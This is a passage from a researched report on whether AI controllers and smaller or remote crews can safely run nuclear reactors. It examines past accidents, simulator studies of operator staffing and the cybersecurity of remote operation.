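Prometheus plans to get real data from two reactors at the laboratory: NRAD, a research reactor of about 300 kilowatts that has been there since 1977, and MARVEL, a microreactor still under development that should produce 85 kilowatts of heat and 20 kilowatts of electricity. The laboratory expects to connect MARVEL to a small local grid in late 2027 or early 2028. MARVEL would be a considerable step up from PUR-1 because it has to supply electricity to users, and a controller that scrams it needlessly would interrupt that supply.

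### China's ADANES

In July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented plans for an AI-based nuclear system at a conference in Shanghai. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that lists the system's five layers: a shared data store, physics-based models of the plant, control of the physical equipment, coordination of AI agents, and continuous improvement. The layers are meant to cover the plant's whole life, from design to maintenance. Wang Shoujun, president of the Chinese Nuclear Society, expects AI to play a "core role" throughout.

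ADANES stands for Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, a type of reactor, though Zaremba treats it as the name of the AI. In an accelerator-driven reactor, the multiplication factor k always stays below 1, so the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. A particle accelerator fires protons at a heavy-metal target, which releases neutrons, and the fuel multiplies them. With k at 0.97, for example, each neutron from the target leads to about 33 in total, including itself, because 1/(1 − 0.97) is roughly 33. Switching off the beam stops the chain reaction almost at once.

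Zaremba also quotes a claim that ADANES "fundamentally changes the safety logic" of conventional reactors. The accelerator could justify such a claim, but AI has little to do with it. A reactor that stops when its beam stops would have this advantage even with a full crew and no AI, though its fuel would still produce decay heat. It is unknown how much the AI layers would add. China is building what China Daily calls an "engineering verification platform" for the system, and its results would be the first real evidence.

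### The first pilot microreactors

In June 2026 two new American reactors went critical under a Department of Energy pilot programme. POWER (2026) reported that the first was Mark-0, a microreactor cooled by sodium heat pipes, which Antares built at Idaho National Laboratory. The second was Valar Atomics' Ward 250, a gas-cooled design in Utah.

POWER's notices do not say how many people ran either reactor, but the number would reveal little about the staff needed for routine operation. Both tests were at "zero power", where the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. Developers use such tests to check that the core behaves as they calculated. The fuel contains hardly any fission products and therefore produces hardly any decay heat, so the tests cannot show whether passive cooling works. They also involve a new core and specialists who are there to watch it, conditions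 very different from routine unattended operation. Crew sizes will become informative once one of these reactors has spent several months at full power supplying a customer.

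## What operators did in accidents

Official investigations of reactor accidents contain evidence both for and against removing operators. In several accidents operators made serious mistakes, though a bad design, a misleading instrument or a poor procedure had usually made those mistakes likely. Other crews saved damaged plants, but much of what they did was physical work that software cannot do.

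An AI controller would have done better only with accurate readings, working actuators (the motors, pumps and valves that carry out commands) and the authority to use them.

### A control rod lifted by hand

SL-1 was a US Army prototype of a small power plant for remote bases, such as those in the Arctic. It produced 3 MW of heat and stood at the government's reactor testing station in Idaho. On 3 January 1961, three military operators were reassembling it after maintenance when it exploded and killed them. The explosion was the first fatal accident at a US power reactor.

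*Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents* (Tardiff, 1962) reports that workers at SL-1 had removed some of the control-rod drives and the evening crew had to put them back. One step was to lift the central rod by hand and clamp it in place. Instructions limited the lift to 4 inches, but the rod had no stop, so the operator had to judge the height. The designers had kept the core as small as possible, which gave the central rod such a large effect that raising it alone to between 14 and 16 inches would make the reactor critical. Investigators later found the rod jammed at 20 inches.

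Nobody knows why the rod rose so far. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the investigation board suggested, as the least implausible explanation, that the rod might have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it. The rod drives had a history of trouble. Of about 4,300 movements in the logs, 84 were unsatisfactory, and there were 33 cases of sluggish or sticking rods in the last two months. The crews had got used to this and formally reported very little of it.

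The board absolved the military crews as a group. It held the contractor that ran the reactor directly responsible, and traced further responsibility up through the Commission's own managers. Staffing policy may also have contributed. According to a passage from the board's report quoted in the encyclopedia article *SL-1*, the Commission's Idaho office and the Army did not want supervisors on night shifts for routine work, because they were trying to learn how the plant would run with military personnel alone. Everyone considered reassembling the rod drives routine. After the accident, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the Commission required fully qualified supervision for maintenance and operation.

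No controller could have held the rod down, because the crew had not yet reconnected its drive. Software monitoring the neutron detectors might have sounded a warning, but most of the recorders were off and nobody was in the control room. If the rod came free suddenly, a warning would have been too late. The board estimated that reactivity rose by 0.01 to 0.02 at a rate of 0.02 to 0.04 per second, so the rise lasted at most a second. A metal stop limiting the rod's lift to 4 inches would have prevented the accident. Software could have helped more in the preceding weeks, by showing managers that the rods were sticking more often.

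### A valve that looked closed

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor scrammed, and rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A control room light went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, so the valve looked closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before anyone shut the backup valve behind it, and about half the core melted.

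Emergency pumps had started automatically within minutes and could have kept the core covered. The operators cut the pumps' flow sharply because a gauge showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and they had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely. But water was leaving through the valve at the top of the tank while steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed more water in. The presidential commission that investigated found that the operators' actions turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It attributed those actions to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents.

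An almost identical incident had happened earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, on 24 September 1977. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the plant lost feedwater and its relief valve stuck open. His crew worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and shut the backup valve. They had an advantage over the crew at Three Mile Island because their reactor had been running at only about 9 per cent power and had much less decay heat.

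Of these accidents, Three Mile Island is the strongest case for machine diagnosis. Pressure and temperature readings showed that water in the reactor was boiling, and the pumps and the backup valve responded to commands from the control room. But a fixed rule against reducing the emergency flow until the water was well below boiling point would have saved the core without AI. A learned controller might even have repeated the operators' mistake of reducing the flow if its training, like theirs, had penalised a high level in the pressuriser.

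Automatic control made a similar error at the Westinghouse Testing Reactor in Pennsylvania on 3 April 1960. According to Tardiff, one fuel element partly melted and steam formed inside it, which lowered reactivity. Power fell from 38 to 17 MW in about two minutes. Automatic control withdrew its rod to the limit to restore power, and the operators, who did not see the drop as abnormal, withdrew the other rods by hand. Power returned to about 38 MW, radiation alarms went off, and the operators scrammed the reactor nine minutes after power began to fall.

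Raising the power made the damage worse. A controller trained only to track a power target, like several of those in the simulation studies, would probably also raise the power. Its designers would have to train it to stop when power drops without explanation.

### Two verdicts on Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. Reactor power had fallen far below the planned level and xenon was building up, so they withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the reactor running. When the test began, the pumps slowed and more of the cooling water boiled. In that type of reactor, steam raises reactivity because the water it replaces absorbs neutrons.

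The operators then scrammed the reactor. Each control rod had a length of graphite beneath the part that absorbs neutrons. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised reactivity further. This was probably decisive, though nobody knows for certain what began the surge that destroyed the reactor.

Soviet officials blamed the operators at a meeting in Vienna that August. The safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found their account plausible, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, nuclear professionals in other countries adopted its emphasis on human error. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the advisers re-examined the operators' actions and put more of the blame on the reactor's design.

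| What the operators did | What the advisers concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 MW of heat | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Let power drop to 30 MW | Apparently not an operator error; the control system may have malfunctioned |
| Turned off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Disabled a shutdown signal from the turbines | Procedures required this at low power |
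| Left too few rods in the core | A real violation, but they probably did not know the number |
| Changed the test on the spot | A serious failing, because the plant was not in the planned condition |

A controller would have had poor information. The detectors in use at low power were outside the core, all at mid-height, so they could not show how power was divided between the top and bottom halves, which were behaving almost like separate reactors. A computer 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate how much control the remaining rods provided, and it became unreliable during the test.

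The actuators were no better, since the emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The staff could disable some safety systems by connecting wires between terminals, and they could presumably have overridden an AI controller too. A simple interlock might have worked if it had shut the reactor down while enough rods were still partly in the core. The reactor had none because its designers had left the rod margin out of the protection system.

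Training on a simulator might have made a controller overconfident. If the simulator had been built from the design documents, the controller would have learned that the reactor was stable, because the documents stated that steam lowered reactivity both in a new core and in routine operation. Later calculations showed that losing all the water during routine operation would instead raise reactivity by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction, far more than any control system could handle.

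### Three rescues

On 22 March 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around cables and set fire to a foam seal (What is Nuclear, *The Browns Ferry Fire*). *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) uses the fire as an example of common-cause failure because it disabled every emergency core-cooling system on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2. The Unit 1 operator scrammed the reactor at 12:51 pm. Within minutes, the only water still reaching it came from a small pump that serves the control-rod drives, according to the operator's statement, reproduced by the Canadian campaign group CCNR.

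That pump could not replace the water that was boiling away. A larger one, the condensate booster pump, was still working but could not push water into the reactor against its normal pressure. At 1:20 pm the operators opened relief valves to bring the pressure down. The water level fell from about 200 inches above the fuel to about 48 before it recovered. The valves failed closed at 6 pm, and the NRC's chronology shows that the operators did not regain control of them until 9:50 pm.

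Davis-Besse had a second serious loss of feedwater at 1:35 am on 9 June 1985. A control fault tripped one of its two main feed pumps. The licensee's staff told the NRC that operators had put the other pump in manual control because of earlier problems, so the automatic system could not speed it up. A false signal then closed the main steam valves and cut off the steam that drove the second pump. An operator tried to start the auxiliary pumps but pushed the wrong buttons, which closed valves between those pumps and the steam generators. The valves would not reopen, the auxiliary pumps tripped, and both steam generators boiled dry. The plant had no feedwater for about 12 minutes.

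The third rescue was at Fukushima Daini in Japan, 12 km from the Daiichi plant where three reactors melted down. All four Daini reactors scrammed after the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The tsunami then disabled the seawater pumps that removed decay heat from three of them. TEPCO's *Chronology of Main Events at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* notes that one outside power line kept working, so the operators, unlike those at Daiichi, could still read their instruments. By about 6 a.m. on 12 March, the pools that absorb steam from the three reactors had reached 100°C. TEPCO reported that the staff restored cooling during 14 March and that the last reactor reached cold shutdown at 7:15 a.m. on 15 March.

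The crews' work divides into decisions that a controller might have made and jobs that needed hands.

| | Decisions and commands from the control room | Physical work in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Lowered the pressure so that an ordinary pump could cool the core | Fought the fire |
| Davis-Besse | Tried to restart the pumps and reopen the valves | Opened jammed valves by hand, restarted the pump turbines, and put a disconnected electric pump back into service |
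| Fukushima Daini | Kept the reactors covered with water from other systems and chose which to repair first | About 200 people laid 9 km of heavy cable by hand, and others replaced flooded motors |

A controller at Browns Ferry would have depended on the cables that were burning. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the panel lights gave false indications and that circuits in both of the plant's redundant safety divisions were failing. With accurate readings, a planning program might have come up with using the booster pump if its builders had included that pump in its model of the plant. They might well have left it out because it was not emergency equipment.

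At Davis-Besse, an operator confused two buttons, which an automated controller would not have done. But automatic equipment produced the false signal, and no command could open a jammed valve. The NRC's *Loss of main and auxiliary feedwater event at the Davis-Besse Plant* attributes the event to equipment faults and several operator errors. The crew also ended the emergency, and the report describes extensive work by operators outside the control room.

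As a last resort, the crew at Davis-Besse could also have pumped water into the reactor and let it escape through the relief valve into the containment building. The emergency procedure called for this once both steam generators were dry. The shift supervisor held off, expecting feedwater back within minutes and knowing that the released water would contaminate the building. A controller that followed the procedure strictly would have started at once, which would have been safer but would have meant a long clean-up. A licensee that gives a machine this authority has to decide in advance how much expense the machine may incur for the sake of safety.

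Of these accidents, Fukushima Daini is the one where a controller would have helped least, because the response depended most on people. The instruments worked and the reactors deteriorated over days, so the staff had time to think and to bring in motors from elsewhere. Neither an operator on duty nor a remote supervisor could have done that work alone. A company that plans to run reactors unattended would need a similar workforce that could reach the site, possibly after a disaster that has blocked the roads.

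Some accidents are stopped without human action. On 30 September 1970, the safety rods at the N Reactor in Washington State failed to insert after an automatic scram signal. A separate backup system immediately shut the reactor down, according to *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970*. This supports the argument that a second safeguard does not have to be human, at least when its job is to stop the chain reaction, which in this case required no diagnosis or repair.

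### Warnings from earlier events

Davis-Besse's stuck valve of 1977 was one of several warnings that people failed to use. The chapter *Accidents and Destructive Tests* counts SL-1 as the third recorded accident in which someone withdrew a rod by hand, and says nobody had bothered to write the lesson down. At Davis-Besse, a new pressure instrument had twice produced false signals like the one that closed the steam valves in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005) argues that the 1985 event would not have happened if the licensee had fixed the problem instead of tolerating it.

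In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could raise reactivity. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but never changed it. The IAEA's advisers report that many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

AI could be useful here without controlling anything. Software can compare logs from many plants and detect that rods are sticking more often or that a false signal keeps recurring. This would suit a company with dozens of identical microreactors, because a fault in one is probably present in the others. But the SL-1 crews already knew about the sticking rods, and the Soviet designer knew about the graphite, so a better alarm would have changed the outcome only if it had reached someone willing to stop the reactor.

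### Counting human error

The US Department of Energy's 2009 handbook on human performance attributes about 80 per cent of events to human error. It attributes about 70 per cent of those errors to weaknesses in the organisation, such as bad procedures, and only about 30 per cent to the person handling the equipment. Individual mistakes therefore account for about 24 per cent of events (0.8 × 0.3). Some of those individuals are maintenance workers, so even a perfect AI operator would prevent less than a quarter of events, not 80 per cent. These percentages are rules of thumb for industrial facilities in general, not a count of reactor accidents.

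In the early 2000s, Idaho's national laboratory studied 37 significant events at US plants for the NRC. Latent errors, which were present before the event began, were about four times as common as errors people made during it. Automating the control room would leave most latent errors in place and could add some, since people also design and maintain the automation.

The percentages depend heavily on how investigators classify each event. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* starts the sequence with a failed capacitor, followed by an operator pushing the wrong buttons. A database that records the first cause would list this as an equipment failure, while one that records any human contribution would list it as human error. Browns Ferry counts as human error because a worker started the fire with a candle, although the operators responded well. Chernobyl would have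 been classified as operator error in 1986 and mainly as a design failure in 1992, although the operators' actions were the same in both accounts.

Operators' share of failures also doesn't show how often they fail. SL-1's logs record 84 unsatisfactory rod-drive movements in about 4,300, or 2 per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for operators, because nobody counts the decisions they get right. If operators make nearly all the difficult decisions at a plant, they will also make most of the mistakes, even if they are very good at the job.

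Successful rescues are especially hard to count because investigators arrive after something has gone badly wrong, while a crew that notices a drifting level and corrects it may leave only a line in a log. Better figures would come from choosing ordinary shifts at random, listing every time an operator stepped in, and replaying each case on a simulator without the operator. This would estimate how often crews help and how often they do harm, which a handful of famous accidents cannot show. Laboratory studies measure only how operators perform when they know researchers are watching.

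Most of the famous cases also come from large plants. When the Browns Ferry operators opened the relief valves, 29 minutes after the scram, decay heat was about 1.2 per cent of full power, or roughly 40 MW. A 10 MW microreactor would produce only about 0.12 MW at the same point, so these rescues are weak evidence for keeping operators at a reactor that small. SL-1 was closer to that size, but decay heat did not cause that accident. Its lesson for microreactor developers is that no maintenance worker should be able to make the reactor critical by moving a single rod.

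## Studies of people supervising automated reactors

Accident records mostly describe crews that each ran one reactor and handled its controls every day. Developers of small reactors instead plan for one person or a small team to watch several automated reactors and occasionally step in. Researchers have tested parts of this job on simulators, with small groups of operators or larger groups of students.

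### How supervision can fail

People can be slow to take over a reactor after long monitoring because they need time to work out what the plant is doing and where it is heading. Psychologists call losing track of this a loss of situation awareness. For example, a supervisor may have watched ten reactors for six hours without touching anything when the automation on one of them hands over control because two sensors disagree. The supervisor may not know that the automation cut this reactor's power an hour ago, or why. Supervisors may also have lost the skill to run the reactor by hand, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. They can also trust the automation too much. A supervisor who has seen 200 correct recommendations may approve the next one without checking it.

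Morrow and Hughes Green, human-factors psychologists at the NRC, expect operators of advanced reactors to alternate between long quiet periods and sudden heavy demands more than today's operators do. They also warn that too little trust in automation leads people to intervene unnecessarily, and that operators could make new kinds of errors, such as acting on the wrong reactor.

Over-trust and loss of awareness can appear within an hour, so researchers can study them on a simulator. Skill decay takes months, so the NRC, Halden and NuScale experiments, which used short test sessions, provide almost no evidence about it.

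### A procedure aid that is sometimes wrong

There is little direct evidence on how reactor crews use AI advice. The closest comes from two NRC experiments with a computerised procedure aid that contained no AI and was designed to make occasional mistakes. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes both experiments. Each participant worked at touchscreens as one member of a three-person crew, and researchers played the other two members from a script.

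In the first experiment, 45 students at the University of Central Florida worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power. It had 17 steps for checking a reading or control, four for watching an instrument for a change, and four for moving a control. Each student did the procedure twice, once under operation by consent and once under operation by exception. The aid was about 90 per cent reliable and gave a wrong result on two of the checks. The students also had to monitor 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent, which happened ten times in each run.

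Students responded faster on some tasks under operation by exception, but they felt more time pressure, perhaps because they had only a set time to object. Giving the machine more authority did not reliably reduce the person's workload.

The second experiment, with 31 novices, added a task in which they adjusted the plant's output to follow demand. They rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Their average rating was about 17 out of 100, compared with about 30 in earlier simulations of a conventional plant. Recordings of brain activity also suggested that they were under-stimulated, but their accuracy on the gauges was only about 60 per cent.

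Low workload therefore did not mean that people had attention to spare, but designers who plan to give one person many reactors may take a low workload score as a sign that the person can handle more.

Participants accepted the aid's recommendation about 94 per cent of the time on checks but only 47 per cent of the time when watching for a change, the task they did worst. If the aid was about 90 per cent reliable on both tasks, they must have accepted some wrong advice on the checks and rejected at least 43 of every 90 correct recommendations when watching for a change. Telling such people to trust the aid more, or less, would help with one task and make the other worse, so they would need to know how reliable it is at each.

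Watkins and colleagues found no general tendency towards complacency. But their sample gave them only a 38 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation between trust and performance, so they could easily have missed a real one. The participants were also novices who used the aid for a single session. Earlier work at the same facility found that former operators and students had broadly similar workloads on step-by-step tasks, but nobody had shown that their trust in automation was similar. An experienced operator might recognise a bad recommendation that a student could not, or might stop checking after two years of good ones. Students also have no operating skill to lose, so the study could not test whether using the aid erodes it.

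An AI adviser's mistakes could also be more persuasive than this aid's, because a language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis, whereas the aid only filled in steps of a fixed procedure. A better test would give licensed crews unfamiliar faults and a mixture of right and wrong AI diagnoses, then compare their performance with that of crews without an adviser. In March 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) still listed human-in-the-loop tests of ACORN, its predictive controller, as planned.

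### Students in place of operators

Researchers often use students as subjects because licensed operators are few and busy. Idaho's Rancor Microworld, a simplified simulator of a small modular reactor, is meant to make such experiments cheaper. According to *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*, developers of advanced reactors already use it to design their control rooms. The NRC has a version that shows several reactors on one display.

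In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) used the Rancor simulator to examine how professional operators and students differ. One such comparison involved 20 operators and 20 students. In earlier preliminary tests, operators did better than students had, and the operators considered the simulator representative of real process control.

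Student results are therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often operators will fail. If students miss twice as many alarms with six reactors as with three, operators will probably miss more too, but a licensee could not use the students' error rate in a safety case. The simplified plant also limits the results because it has fewer systems than a real one, so a fault has fewer possible causes and is easier to diagnose.

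### Fewer people and more reactors at Halden

The Halden programme in Norway tests licensed operators on more detailed simulators. *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) reports the programme's recent work on running six reactors from one room and summarises two earlier experiments.

In the first study, published in 2000, Hallbert and Morisseau compared crew sizes at a conventional Finnish plant and at a simulated version of it with passive safety features. At the conventional plant, crews of four did better than crews of three. At the passive plant, crews of two did better than crews of four, although the smaller crews reported a heavier workload, particularly the person who was both supervisor and operator. Hallbert and Morisseau attributed the difference to control-room features that suited different crew sizes.

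In the second experiment, crews of three controlled either one or two highly automated nuclear processes. They performed their tasks better with one but had better situation awareness with two. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that crews with two processes may have neglected some tasks to keep track of everything. Some participants said the extra responsibility was more than they could handle, even with a colleague's help.

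In 2022 and 2023, Halden recruited 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden for the six-reactor study. They worked in four crews of two and four crews of three. None of them had run several reactors at once, and the researchers let them organise the work as they liked. In the two-person crews, each operator usually took three reactors. In the three-person crews, each operator took two, and the crew often left one person free to watch all six while a second acted and a third checked the action.

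The crews differed most clearly when power in one reactor began to rise abnormally. Every three-person crew noticed the rise on the large overview screen within seconds, while the two-person crews did not notice it for at least a few minutes. A crew that notices such a rise early may be able to correct it before the protection system scrams the reactor.

Training may explain part of this result. The first two crews, each with two people, learned from pictures of the displays, while later crews practised on the simulator. But the other two-person crews also practised on the simulator and still missed the rise. A more likely explanation is that both people were busy, so nobody was free to look at the whole plant. As the scenarios got harder, they stopped checking each other's actions and relied more on alarms.

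Participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 after each scenario, and the ratings did not differ systematically between the two groups. Measuring workload alone would therefore not have revealed the most important effect of removing the third person. Crews of both sizes also talked less when several reactors needed attention, and some operators wrongly assumed that a colleague was handling a task.

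The scenarios lasted only 10 to 20 minutes each and ran in a fixed order, which let crews learn from earlier ones. Arigi and Eitrheim consider simulators less suitable for studying long periods of passive monitoring, so this work did not test how operators take over after a quiet night.

### Three operators for twelve NuScale reactors

NuScale's staffing plan is the main case in which a regulator has used such tests to approve a smaller crew. US staffing rules did not cover more than two reactors run from one control room, so NuScale had to justify its own crew size for a plant with twelve reactors, which it calls modules.

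NuScale Power began with a crew of six licensed operators for twelve reactor modules. A team of operators, engineers and software developers spent several years on displays that would let six people follow all twelve, according to Nuclear Engineering International. NuScale's *NuScale Control Room Staffing Plan* (2021), published together with the NRC's safety evaluation, reports that in August 2016 two six-person crews went through three demanding scenarios on a twelve-module simulator. They did well enough that NuScale then tried crews of three.

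In May 2019, two crews of three each attempted three new scenarios. One person acted as both shift manager and control-room supervisor, and the other two worked the controls. All had served in an earlier NuScale test, for which they received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours on the simulator. They then had another 34 hours of preparation. NuScale used a computer to pick demanding tasks at random, then built the scenarios around them:

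- In one, a module leaked coolant and the crew's attempts to add water could not succeed, so the core was damaged whatever they did.
- In another, one module had a severe accident while other events added to the work.
- In the third, a single event affected every module and the crew had to shut them down by hand, without time pressure.

Observers recorded whether the crews completed each task and how long it took. The crews also filled in NASA's workload questionnaire and, at predetermined points, answered questions about the state of the plant.

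| Role | Average workload (out of 100) | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Second operator | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Supervisor | 18 | 11 | 25 |

The crews finished every time-limited task with time to spare. The only unfinished task was an administrative one that a crew dropped to deal with a fault. Answers to the situation-awareness questions were 97 per cent correct on average. The highest single workload rating was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in the unwinnable scenario.

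Before these tests, the three-person crews had also practised on the 2016 scenarios. They met every time limit and averaged 93 per cent on situation awareness, the same as the six-person crews. This is the most direct comparison of the two crew sizes, but the six-person crews had taken a condensed course, so the smaller crews' extra training could have hidden a drop in performance from having three fewer people.

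The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021. At least two of the three operators must be senior operators, and the crew does not need a shift technical advisor, a post created after Three Mile Island to give crews independent engineering advice. NuScale found that 17 of the 27 advisor tasks remaining after a review were already the supervisor's tasks too. The tests assumed that staff other than the three operators would handle refuelling, firefighting and emergency calls to outside agencies.

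Six successful runs are weak statistical evidence. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The NRC could accept so few because the safety case rests mostly on the reactor design. Operators don't need to act in any accident that the designers must plan for, and only two operator actions matter much in rarer accidents. One person can take either action from the control room, and the 2016 analysis allowed about 90 minutes to add water in the most urgent case. The approval applies only to plants that keep these features and the main display functions.

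The tests also left out some ordinary conditions. All three operators were in the room when each scenario began, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The NRC concluded that two could cope until the third returned. The scenarios were designed to create heavy workloads, so they don't show how operators perform after eight uneventful hours. Low workload ratings are not reassuring about such a shift, because the NRC's novices missed many gauge signals despite a similar average rating.

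The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which independently advises the NRC, agreed that three operators were enough. But in its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), it warned that operators may become over-confident in the computer interface, and recommended drills in which the interface fails partially and confusingly as well as completely. The committee also wanted an independent engineer to join the crew during the first start-up and until the plant had gained experience with several modules. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a separate paper on the value of the technical advisor.

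No plant has yet used the plan in commercial operation. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists it among the approved reports for a later NuScale design. When NRC staff reviewed that design, the human-factors work on its control room was incomplete, so a future licensee will have to show that the finished control room meets the conditions.

### What the industry expects people to do

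In September 2025 Agarwal presented early results from an Idaho National Laboratory survey on how advanced reactors will operate. Thirteen per cent of respondents said they were comfortable with AI in a nuclear plant's autonomous control system, 64 per cent said they were not and 23 per cent were unsure. Thirty-four per cent said AI was necessary for autonomous control, 26 per cent said it was not and 40 per cent were unsure. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth thought AI was necessary but did not say they were comfortable with it.

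Respondents also said how much human action they expected in each phase of operation.

| Phase | Extensive | Moderate | Limited or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| Start-up and shutdown | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Changing conditions | 5% | 46% | 49% |
| Abnormal conditions | 34% | 37% | 29% |

Agarwal calls the respondents "stakeholders" and the results "industry feedback", but does not say how many people responded or who employed them. The percentages in the table are consistent with 37 or 38 answers per phase. In a sample of that size, 13 per cent is about five people, so a few more replies could shift the results noticeably. The survey was also still open when Agarwal reported these results, and the respondents answered before a year of rapid progress in AI.

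Most respondents expected people to do little during steady operation, but 71 per cent expected moderate or extensive human action when something goes wrong, which is the combination Bainbridge warned about. Yet respondents ranked human factors only fourth among six challenges, behind regulation, cybersecurity and cost. They ranked savings on operation and maintenance as the biggest benefit of automation.

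### One person and many reactors

These tests gave one person at most four reactors, not ten. In 2019, one person at Halden controlled three reactors on a simulator that *Evaluation of a Basic Principle SMR Simulator* describes as a teaching tool not designed for research. Later Halden crews had two or three reactors per person, and NuScale's smaller crews had four per person. NuScale's operators also had two colleagues in the room who could notice what they missed.

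The number of reactors per person is only part of the problem, because calls for help can overlap. Suppose each reactor needs an hour of attention once a week, at random times. With ten reactors, about one call in twenty is interrupted by another, or roughly one every two weeks. With fifty, a quarter of calls are interrupted, or about a dozen a week. A storm or a faulty software update could also make all the reactors need attention at once.

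The Halden crews preferred to handle failures one at a time, which is reasonable if the other reactors can shut themselves down and stay cool until the crew gets to them. The studies therefore give some support to having one person supervise many reactors of that kind, at least for public safety. They don't support doing so with reactors that need a person to diagnose problems promptly, and the Halden result suggests that having a second person watching may matter even when the workload seems manageable.

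No commercial microreactor fleet exists, so nobody can observe how its supervisors perform. A closer simulation would put licensed operators on ordinary night shifts for several weeks, introduce a fault on an unannounced night, and time how long they took to notice it and respond correctly. This would be expensive because the operators would spend most of their shifts with no fault to detect. The first fleets could provide better evidence if their owners started with more supervisors than they thought necessary and logged every missed alarm, overlapping call and intervention before reducing the number.

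## Remote supervision, lost connections and cyberattack

One person can supervise ten distant reactors only if the readings they receive are accurate and their commands reach the right reactor unaltered. A control room beside the reactor uses short cables inside a guarded fence, while a remote centre depends on a network that someone else may own and that outsiders can try to break into.

### Isolation and how remote control weakens it

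Older plants are hard to attack remotely partly because they have few outside connections. Many of their controls are analogue, and guidance for digital controls puts the most important systems behind one-way links. These links usually use a data diode like the one at PUR-1, which has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no data can come back in.

A data diode lets someone monitor the reactor remotely but not adjust it. Remote control requires an inbound connection, which makes the plant less isolated. A digital twin that sends recommendations back to the reactor also needs this connection, so Theos and colleagues list authentication (proof of who sent a message) and protection against altered data among the twin's requirements.

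Removing staff weakens security in another way. *Cyber Threat Assessment Methodology for Autonomous and Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors* points out that existing reactors' safety and security arrangements are closely tied to procedures for personnel. An unattended site lacks safeguards such as a worker who has to unlock a cabinet before anyone can change a setting.

How much isolation a plant loses depends on what the remote centre can control. *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* (Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) defines five classes of remote operation and assesses how practical each is under US security rules.

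| Class | What the remote centre can do | Practical? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch only | Already in use |
| 2 | Start programs from a fixed list stored at the reactor | Possibly |
| 3 | Also operate individual equipment that does not affect safety, such as the turbine's steam valve | Possibly |
| 4 | Also operate equipment that affects safety indirectly, which may include control rods | Probably not |
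| 5 | Also operate the protection system and emergency cooling | Probably not |

They see little reason to want class 5, because protection systems are already largely automatic and a remote command might arrive too late.

An AI controller that runs on computers away from the site falls under the same scheme, even if no person sends its commands. The July 2026 demonstration at PUR-1 was remote operation in this sense, because the calculations ran on computers in Idaho. A developer who wants autonomy without a vulnerable link has to install the computers inside the plant.

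### The path of a command

Suppose an operator wants a reactor at an Arctic mine to go from 80 to 90 per cent power. In the example that Oncken and colleagues give of a class 2 design, the command travels as follows:

1. The operator logs in at a workstation. A firewall allows that workstation to reach an intermediate computer in the control centre, called a jump server.
2. The jump server connects to a second jump server at the reactor through an encrypted link, which accepts traffic only between those two fixed sites.
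3. The operator proves their identity again to reach a workstation at the plant.
4. A small industrial computer compares the command with the permitted list and rejects anything else.
5. That computer passes an approved command on as a simple electrical signal, such as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps.
6. The plant's control system reads the current, checks the request against the reactor's present condition and runs its own program to change the power.

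The fifth step provides much of the protection. If 4 milliamps stands for zero power and 20 for full power, a request for 90 per cent is a current of 18.4 milliamps. An intruder who had taken over every computer before that step could change the current but could not use it to send software. At worst, they could request a power level that the designers already allow.

This protection works only if every program on the list is safe whenever anyone starts it. Oncken and colleagues doubt that engineers could show this for a command that opens a single valve, because its effect depends on the state of the rest of the plant. Remote operators would therefore have a short menu, such as setting the power, following demand, starting up and carrying out a planned shutdown. The operators at Browns Ferry saved the core by using a pump that was not emergency equipment. Securing the link with a fixed list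 would rule out that kind of improvisation unless someone had anticipated it.

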